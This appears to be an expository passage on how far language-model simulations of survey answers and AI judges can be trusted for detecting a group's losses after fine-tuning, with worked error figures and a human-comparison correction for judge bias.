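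Language models make large errors when predicting real survey answers. Wu and colleagues used four open models to predict the distribution of answers to survey questions in 131 countries. They measured error by Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for a perfect match. Asking a model to answer as people from a given country gave average distances of 0.32 to 0.42. Their own method, which simulates several viewpoints within each demographic group, reduced this to between 0.27 and 0.29. If a country is evenly split between two answers and the model predicts 80–20, the distance is 0.27 with base-2 logarithms. Errors tended to be larger for groups that made up more of the population.

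Simulated choices could measure a change in a group's opinion correctly even if they got the overall level wrong, as long as the error were the same before and after training. But a developer looking for a 3-point loss would need evidence that the errors cancel almost exactly. Generating more simulated choices doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the simulator's average output more precise.

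AI judges can also miss the improvements that matter most to a user. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared revisions that a model wrote with and without the user's feedback. The revisions based on feedback fixed the user's complaint significantly more often. But when the fix depended on the feedback, AI judges frequently preferred the revision that left the problem in place. A judge that lacks information about what a group cares about could similarly overlook that group's gains.

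Even random judging errors make a group's losses harder to detect. If a judge agrees with the group's members 85% of the time, and its mistakes favour neither model, a true win rate of 47% is measured as 47.9%. Detecting the smaller difference takes about twice as many comparisons. Systematic errors can reverse the result. If fine-tuning makes answers longer, and a judge biased toward length wrongly gives the new model a tenth of the comparisons it should lose, the same true win rate is measured as 52.3%.

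A developer can correct for this by having group members judge some of the same pairs as the AI judge. The average difference between their choices and the judge's estimates the judge's bias for that group. The developer then subtracts this estimate from the judge's result on a much larger set of pairs. If the judge and group members agree on 85% of pairs, detecting a 3-point loss takes about 1,300 human comparisons, instead of 2,200 without the judge. If they agree on less than 75%, this simple correction needs more human comparisons than a test without the judge.
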